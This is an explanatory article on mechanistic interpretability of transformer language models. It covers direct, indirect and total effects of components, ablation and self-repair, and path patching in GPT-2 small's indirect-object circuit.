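# Finding and interpreting neural network components that affect the output only through later components

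## How a component can matter without writing to the output

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. With language models, which continue a text by predicting its next word, researchers often want to know which parts produced a given answer. A quick method is to measure how much each part adds directly to the answer's final score. This method misses parts that act only by changing what later parts compute, even when the answer depends on them.

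### From tokens to logits

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and only these heads move information between token positions. The MLP block is a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A component is any part that researchers treat as one unit, whether a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or a learned feature.

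The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Each component reads its input from this sum through a linear map and writes its result by adding it to the sum. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

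The residual stream has plenty of room for writes that hardly change the logits. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works within 64 or 128. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that the unembedding matrix interacts mostly with a fairly small share of the dimensions. Components can use the others to pass information to each other, and whatever a component writes there stays until a later one deletes it.

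The model takes its prediction from the last token position, so a component at any earlier position cannot add to the logits directly. Its influence has to pass through at least one attention head, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*. A method that measures only direct writes to the output therefore gives every such component a score of zero.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, can be solved by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The repetition becomes visible at the second "John", several tokens before the prediction, so a component that detects it there cannot write directly to the logits for that prediction.

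Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as grammar that makes a name likely, cancels out. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

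### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head determines which positions to take information from and what to do with that information, and researchers can study these two operations separately.

For the position it writes to, the head computes a query vector. For that position and each one before it, the head computes a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give a set of weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector for each position, averages the values according to the pattern, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In symbols, its write at position $i$ is

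$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices, together called the QK part, settle $A$. The OV part settles what the head copies once $A$ is given.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate attention patterns from the rest of a model's computation. They imagine running a model made only of attention layers, recording its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If we ignore normalisation, as they do, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the patterns.

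An earlier component can alter a later head through its query, its key or its value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Through the value route, the later head reads something the earlier component wrote and passes it on, so two heads joined in this way behave much like one combined head. The query and key routes change where the later head attends. Take a head that copies names to the end of the sentence about Mary and John. If an earlier component shifts that head's query so that it stops attending to "John", the head copies "Mary" instead. The earlier component changes the answer, even though what it writes need not contain anything about Mary. The circuit that Wang and colleagues recovered for this task includes heads that act on the queries of later ones.

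### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath and colleagues give definitions for transformers that make all this measurable. The total effect of a component is the change in output when one alters the component and recomputes everything after it. For the direct effect, one alters the component but keeps all later components at the values they had in the original run. For the indirect effect, one leaves the component itself alone and gives the later components the values they would have taken had it been altered. An indirect contributor is a component whose total effect is large although its direct effect is small. (McGrath and colleagues report the change that removal causes, so a helpful component gets a negative number. The figures below reverse the sign.)

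Suppose a toy model has two components and a residual stream with two coordinates, and its output layer uses only the first coordinate. Component A writes 0.2 into the first coordinate and a signal of 1 into the second. Component B takes the second coordinate as its input and adds 3.0 to the first if the signal is present, and nothing otherwise.

| Run | A's write to the logit | B's write to the logit | Logit | Loss against the intact run |
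|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| A removed, B recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 (total effect) |
| A removed, B kept as in the intact run | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 (direct effect) |
| A intact, B set as if A were missing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 (indirect effect) |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and this holds well beyond the toy. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as

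$$\text{logits} = W_U(a + R(a))$$

where $a$ is the component's write and $R(a)$ is everything the model computes after it. Earlier writes also sit in the final sum, but they do not depend on $a$ and drop out of any comparison. Now replace $a$ with some other vector $a'$. The logits change by

$$W_U(a - a') + W_U(R(a) - R(a'))$$

and the two terms are the direct and the indirect effect. $R$ can be as nonlinear as a real network is, as B's all-or-nothing response shows. The split requires only that the component's write and the later writes combine by addition at the end.

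The final normalisation slightly complicates the split between direct and indirect effects. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, it divides the residual stream by a scale factor computed from the stream itself, so removing one component rescales the contribution of every other. They therefore fix the scale factor at its value from the original run, which makes the logits linear in the components' writes and the total effect exactly equal to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In an ordinary experiment the scale factor changes, so the total will differ somewhat from that sum.

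Every change in the logits comes through some component's direct write. A's indirect effect of 3.0 is the change in what B writes, so adding up total effects across components counts this change twice. A's total effect is 3.2 and B's is 3.0, but the logit they produce together is only 3.2.

When the replacement $a'$ is zero, the direct effect reduces to $W_U a$, up to the fixed normalisation. Computing this for a chosen token is called direct logit attribution, and it is informative for some components. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified heads that increment items in a sequence. Passing the model's early representation of "Monday" through such a head's OV matrix and then the unembedding matrix gives "Tuesday" a higher score than the other days.

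For component A, the same projection gives 0.2 and does not reveal the signal. The projection can also mislead. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into a programming language modelled on their operations, warns that projecting an indirect contributor onto the vocabulary yields an illusory interpretation. The projection always ranks tokens, but for such a component the ranking describes a side effect. If the component acts through a later head's values, the relevant calculation is to multiply its write by that head's OV matrix before applying the unembedding. If it changes where the head attends, the relevant calculation is the query-key product instead.

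McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They found that removing early layers had large total effects, even though the direct effects of those layers were close to zero.

### The origin of the definitions in mediation analysis

The three effects come from causal mediation analysis, which researchers in medicine and social science use to study the routes by which a cause produces its result. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. What Pearl calls the natural direct effect is the effect of giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient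 the aspirin they would have taken with it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces the idea to earlier work by Robins and Greenland, who used the terms "pure" direct effect and "total" indirect effect.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the patient recovers under treatment, yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero. All the benefit comes from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin, so one has to decide whether to count it as direct or indirect. Pearl's general formula obtains the total effect by subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change from the direct effect. Here, the indirect effect of the reverse change is the loss of recovery when the treated patient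 stops taking aspirin but stays on the drug. In linear systems, the formula reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Transformers are convenient to analyse because, with the normalisation fixed, a component's write does not interact with later writes in its effect on the logits. The writes do interact when the outcome is something else. For probabilities, the softmax causes the interaction. Attention scores multiply a query by a key, so a component that feeds both can have an effect larger than the sum of its two separate contributions.

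Direct and indirect effects may also have opposite signs. Pearl cites a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which is a known cause of thrombosis. Similarly, if a later component cancels what an earlier one writes, the earlier component has a sizeable direct effect but a total effect near zero.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias. They gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" (about 3.1%) and "she" (22.4%), a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then asked how much of that change ran through a given neuron or head. Researchers can investigate this by running the same sentence through the model as often as needed, with any internal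 value altered. In medicine, answering such a question requires extra assumptions, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Vig and colleagues use "indirect effect" for what McGrath and colleagues call "total effect", which can confuse readers who know the later work. Vig and colleagues treat the edit to the text as the cause and the component as the mediator. A neuron's indirect effect is then the change in the output when the sentence still says "nurse" but the neuron takes its value from the "man" sentence and later layers are recomputed. McGrath and colleagues call this the neuron's total effect because they treat the component itself as the cause.

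Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of individual heads nearly summed to the total effect, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear model. But in GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of all neurons, measured one at a time, added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together gave 112.3. Measuring components one at a time can therefore miss most of their joint effect.

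### Ways of removing or replacing a component

So far, "removing" a component has meant setting its output to zero, which is called zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an earlier component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across the set but keeps what stays the same.

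Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts each time. Averaged over these, the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero, though single replacements varied a good deal. Patching is the broader term for inserting an activation from one run into another. In any of these experiments, later components may change their behaviour to compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda observed it across several model families (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024).

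Patching is most informative when the second prompt is a counterfactual prompt, meaning that it differs from the original only in the respect under study. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Claire gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the prompt no longer singles out one answer. They computed the averages for their ablations over prompts of this type, separately for each template. Averaging over sentences of the original type would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats one.

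The choice of replacement can determine whether an indirect contributor shows up. Suppose component A in the toy model writes its signal on every prompt in the reference set. Mean ablation then leaves the signal in place, so B still adds 3.0 and A's indirect effect is zero. Under zero ablation, A's indirect effect is 3.0. Both values are correct because each measures the effect relative to a different replacement.

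### "Direct" depends on the units

The definitions above count a route as direct only if it runs straight along the residual stream. Other studies define direct routes differently, depending on which components they treat as units. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads, so when they measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they froze the other heads but let the MLP blocks recompute. A route from a head through an MLP to the output therefore counted as direct.

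In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite choice, treating a route through attention as direct and one through another MLP feature as indirect. Their attribution graphs map the computation on one prompt, using learned features as nodes in place of the MLP blocks. An edge between two features, or from a feature to a logit, sums all the linear routes between them, including those through the OV parts of attention heads. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, accordingly describes what it computes as the "direct effect" of each feature on the others.

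The toy model shows how much this can matter. Its component B could be an MLP block, a head that copies A's signal, or a head that attends elsewhere because of the signal. The table gives A's direct effect on the logit in each case.

| What B is | McGrath and colleagues: everything later frozen | Wang and colleagues: other heads frozen, MLPs recomputed | Ameisen and colleagues: attention patterns frozen, MLP features as nodes |
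|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP block | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| A head that copies A's signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| A head that A's signal redirects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the other cells that read 0.2, the missing 3.0 appears as an indirect effect. For the bottom right cell it appears nowhere, because an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns takes the patterns as given and leaves out whatever produced them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* starts from the attention patterns and traces the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to one token rather than another.

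Negative results need the same care. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that removing an early head lowered the model's predictive accuracy. To test whether four later heads carried this effect, the researchers removed the early head again while holding those four at their original outputs. On the fifth of the sample most affected by dust, holding them fixed reduced the damage by only 3%, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The four heads evidently mediate little of the effect, but it could still be indirect, because the MLP layers and all the other heads were free to respond.

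## Measuring what direct attribution misses

One can identify indirect contributors by looking for components whose direct effect on the answer's logit differs from their total effect. These differences are easy to find but harder to interpret, because changing one component often changes the outputs of later ones.

### Computing the two scores

Direct effects are cheap. A single forward pass yields every component's write $c$ at the last position, and direct logit attribution converts each write into a contribution to the logit of token $t$:

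$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, including the learned gain of the final normalisation, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which that normalisation divides the residual stream in the same run. For a single neuron, $c$ is its activation times its output vector. With $\sigma$ fixed, the contributions of all components and the initial token embedding sum to the logit, apart from any bias term.

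As with the logit difference, a contribution is meaningful only relative to other tokens. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They subtracted the average contribution over A, B, C and D to isolate the choice between the letters. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also have given high scores to components that merely favour answer letters over other tokens.

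Measuring total effects on the same quantity takes one patched run per component for each counterfactual prompt. Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, so patching every component at one token position takes 5,200 runs per pair of prompts.

The two scores also need the same baseline. If the patch replaces $c$ with the vector $c'$ that the component writes on another prompt, the matching direct score is $u_t \cdot (c - c')/\sigma$. McGrath and colleagues note that the extra term in $c'$ is typically negligible if the other prompts are well chosen. It matters for a component that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt.

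Normalisation causes a further problem. Removing components tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up every logit. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, therefore measures damage by the margin, the target logit minus its strongest competitor's logit. In GPT-2, a typical target logit was −77.8, so rescaling it by 1% moves it by almost 0.8. The raw logit and the margin gave opposite directions for an effect there in 39% of cases at the median number of removed components.

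### Reading the two scores together

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | The component writes its result to the output itself | What it writes, by projecting onto the vocabulary |
| Low | High | Indirect contributor | Which later components carry the effect |
| High | Low | Self-repair, erasure or routes that cancel | How later components' direct effects change after the ablation |
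| Low | Low | Irrelevant on these prompts, or redundant | Joint ablation, and patching in the reverse direction |

The successor heads described by Gould and colleagues affect the output mainly through their direct contribution to the logits. The step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is visible in that contribution, so direct attribution, which takes little compute, is enough to find these heads and suggest their function.

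When a component's direct effect is high and its total effect is low, it helps to compute direct logit attribution for every later component before and after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues used this method. A later component that lowers the answer's logit in the intact run, but stops doing so after the ablation, was erasing the earlier component's contribution. A backup component starts raising the answer's logit, or raises it more, only after the ablation. In both cases the ablation lowers the logit by less than the direct effect would suggest, but only erasure affects the logit in the intact model.

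### How far the scores diverge in practice

Lieberum and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on a large model. They averaged direct effects over 128 questions from six topics of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. At the last position, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. They then patched each of these components with its activation from a question with a different correct letter.

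The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. They also warned that mixing activations from two prompts, or holding the scale factor fixed, might have distorted the numbers.

One head in layer 24 had a total effect far above its direct effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for the 45 components with the highest direct effects. They found this head because it also had some direct effect on the logits, and they would have missed an indirect contributor that had none.

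McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer of Chinchilla 7B, and the effect of removing it, on 1,209 factual prompts. The two scores correlated poorly except in late layers, and for most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger. This surprised them, because removing a layer should eliminate its direct effect and also disrupt any later layers that rely on it.

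Oskin studied much smaller units in a model he trained himself, using the GPT-2 small architecture. The units were single neurons and single attention channels (coordinates of a head's output before the output matrix), 46,080 in total. He scored each by its direct contribution and zeroed the highest-scoring ones at the position of the prediction. The later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components in the later half changed 32% of the predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 in the earlier half. Per unit of direct contribution, late components had about half the causal effect of early ones.

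This result shows that direct attribution overstates the importance of late layers in that model, but it may understate the problem. Oskin ranked the components by direct contribution before removing them, so a component that acts only through others could not be among the 16. However, he notes that models trained by other people do not always show the same pattern. The share of changed predictions is also a coarse measure, because the top token's logit can fall a lot and still be the highest.

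Oskin also compared the drop in the target logit with the sum of the direct contributions he had removed. When he removed the top 4, 16 and 64 components, the logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of that sum. He attributes the shortfall to self-repair.

Oskin traced the inputs of each high-scoring component backward to find the components that direct scores miss. In GPT-2, this expanded the set behind a typical prediction from 81 components to 984, or about 2% of the model. Removing the larger set changed 97% of predictions, but that set includes the original 81, so this result alone does not show that the added components matter. A test on his own model provides stronger evidence, because removing the sources he had identified for a component reduced its activation by two thirds, while removing equally many random upstream components left it unchanged.

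### Writes that later components erase

Direct logit attribution treats a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end, but later components can remove it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points in a four-layer model. The output of one first-layer head persisted through the second layer, and then six of the eight third-layer heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed 90.7% of it.

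To test whether the six heads were responding to the first one, the researchers subtracted its write from the input to their value vectors. 91% of the write then remained after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12% in an ordinary run. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions.

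They then chose prompts on which the attribution would mislead. One ended "either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head a sizeable contribution in favour of "bottom" over "top". But the contribution stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text from 300 random samples, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word. Its score would have been near zero with $c - c'$ in place of $c$. This is one head in a small model, with tokens picked to match its output, so the example shows that the error is possible but not that it is common.

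Erasure may be widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary runs, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the two writes averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If two writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first.

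In pairs of layers that showed the reversal, the second layer almost fully reversed some directions of what the first layer wrote and reinforced others. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern, so findings about how long a write persists in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and did not measure effects on logits, so their figures can't be used to estimate how wrong a direct attribution would be for any one head.

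### Self-repair

Suppose we add a third component, C, to the earlier toy model. C adds nothing to the logit when B writes to it, but adds 1.8 when B does not.

| Intervention | Logit | Loss against the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | – |
| Remove B | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Remove C | 3.2 | 0 |
| Remove B and C together | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Remove A | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Remove A, with C held at its original output | 0 | 3.2 |

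B contributes 3.0 directly to the logit in the intact run, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1.2, its measured total effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's own direct effect, so self-repair here is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8.

C also masks part of A's effect. Removing A stops B from writing, which activates C, so A's total effect is 1.4 instead of 3.2. An indirect contributor can therefore look unimportant when another component compensates for the one it acts through. If C also needed A's signal to activate, it would stay off when A was removed, and A's total effect would be 3.2.

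Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where heads they called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When they removed these heads, later heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

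Backup heads may be less specialised than their name suggests. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed from the model. The heads also began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this account, the input contains a signal that a name needs copying, and the first head capable of responding to the signal also removes it, so later heads don't receive it. McDougall and colleagues traced part of the backup behaviour to heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy. Removing the heads that promote the token also weakens this suppression.

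McGrath and colleagues called the phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, a single later attention layer compensated for much of the lost effect, while the others hardly changed. Late MLP layers also reduced the logit of the most likely token less than before. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also predictable from the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

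Because whole layers are large components to remove and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text. For Pythia-1B, an open model, they used a million tokens. Many later heads showed self-repair on average, though the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit at all.

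They expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of this. But heads in the last layer showed self-repair too, even in models where no head or MLP block comes after them. The remaining cause was the final normalisation. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are its scale factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original factor, then for a head with nothing else after it

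$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

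The choice of ablation affects how much normalisation contributes to apparent repair. We can see this in the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect. Ablating the head shrank the normalisation scale factor on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Much of what looks like repair may therefore be a side effect of the intervention. The model need not have a mechanism for replacing lost components that it would never use in normal operation.

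Small numbers of neurons also contribute to this repair. If an earlier head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction and lowers the logit by only 0.3. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the repairing neurons mostly differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers therefore cannot list the repairing neurons once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.

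Patrawala and colleagues add evidence on how quickly later layers respond by scaling one layer's write up or down in the input to the next layer. The larger the write, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the write, the next layer partly restored it, especially early in the model. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the reversal they observed in intact runs.

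It is less clear how much self-repair affects the search for indirect contributors. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects on the logits. They mention anecdotally that previous-token heads, which make information about the preceding token available to later heads, do not seem to show self-repair. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the model also replaces the features that an ablated layer would have supplied to later layers. The problem is probably manageable for components with large effects, because incomplete repair still leaves a measurable effect. Components near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

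### Causes that single ablations overlook

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that some of these errors follow from the logic of counterfactual tests. Under such a test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break if one rock were removed, so the test identifies neither throw as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum activation. Removing either one would then change little, so both could have low direct and low total effects.

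Backup heads are an example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Researchers can find the backup by removing the first cause and searching again. Overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes act at once, is harder to detect because researchers don't know which components to remove together.

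Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add, so each one remains detectable. But a later experiment by Oskin suggests that a prediction often has more than one possible source, at least in his small model. He searched for small sets of components that would reproduce a prediction when he zeroed all the others at that position, and typically needed eight. He then repeated the search from a random starting set. When both searches succeeded, the two sets shared no components in about a fifth of cases. Zeroing the other components also removes any that push against the answer, so the experiment does not establish that both sets are sufficient in the intact model.

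Mueller raises another difficulty for indirect contributors in particular. A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, without A affecting the output. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, which saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a component may activate a later one and also trigger something that cancels the resulting effect on the output.

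One way around this is to measure effects on an intermediate component instead of the output. Marks and colleagues had published a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, in which an important succession feature had no inputs. Mueller reran their method to explain that feature's activation. He found earlier features that detect particular numbers and feed into features for number sequences, which in turn feed into features for increasing sequences. The drawback is that the method finds many more components, some of which have little to do with the behaviour. He suggests using varied prompts to filter out those that matter only for a particular kind of text.

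Removing components jointly can reveal redundant causes. Vig and colleagues showed the value of joint tests when they found that changing all neurons together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and Chinchilla 70B has about 13 million pairs. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the component that most increases the joint effect. This search can still fail at the first step if neither member of a redundant pair has any effect on its own.

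Patching in both directions detects some of these cases with less computation. This means removing a component's activation from a run where the behaviour occurs, and also inserting it into a run where the behaviour is absent. If either of two components is enough on its own, removing one does not prevent the behaviour, but inserting one should produce it.

To keep self-repair from masking a component's effect, researchers can hold the compensating parts at their original values during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation, or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the normalisation most. Freezing every later component as well would leave only the direct effect and remove the indirect effect that researchers want to measure. In the toy model, measuring A's full effect of 3.2 requires freezing C while letting B respond. Path patching allows such selective interventions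 by changing the inputs to chosen later components.

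## Tracing causes backward with path patching

A component's total effect shows that later parts of the model depend on it, but not which ones. Researchers can find out which by changing what the component sends to one later component and leaving everything else it sends unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced this technique, path patching, in their study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They first looked for attention heads that write to the logits, then for the heads that those heads depend on, and so on back toward the input.

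### Patching a single route

Path patching requires two prompts, a sender and a receiver. The model shows the behaviour on the original prompt, while the counterfactual prompt lacks the information behind it. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure then has five steps:

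1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP blocks and normalisation recompute.
3. During that run, record what the receiver would now compute, such as a head's new query vector.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen and the sender back to normal, but insert the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after the receiver recomputes.
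5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved from its original value.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route through a third head, so the recorded value reflects only what the sender passes to the receiver along the residual stream or through MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In the toy model with components A, B and C, B adds 3.0 to the logit if it receives A's signal, and C adds 1.8 if B writes nothing. Suppose we patch the path from A to B, using a counterfactual in which A is missing. A still writes 0.2 directly to the logit, B writes nothing and C adds 1.8, so the logit falls from 3.2 to 2.0. It falls by only 1.2, rather than the 3.0 that B had added, because we recompute C in the final run. Path patching controls how the sender reaches the receiver, but self-repair after the receiver can still hide part of the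 effect.

### The indirect-object circuit, from the output back

The counterfactual prompts for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" contain three unrelated names, so patching a route that carries information about the repeated name should lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the 12 layers.

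With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching any of the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed early representations of names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these negative name movers attend to names but lower their logits. The researchers speculate that negative name movers protect the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong.

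Direct logit attribution could have found these five heads, but it could not have done the next step. The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues next asked why these heads attend to "Mary". They took the name movers' queries at the last token as the new receiver. Patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) through this route substantially lowered the logit difference. None of the four had stood out when the receiver was the logits. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named these four the S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the sentence's subject.

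The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads send the name movers both a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies the place in the sentence to avoid.

To separate the two, the researchers took the outputs of these four heads from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", where "John" is still the repeated name but first occurs where "Mary" used to be. This inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" inverts both. Using random names in the same positions keeps the position signal and makes the token signal uninformative. Combining these changes gave six conditions, with the following logit differences:

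| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

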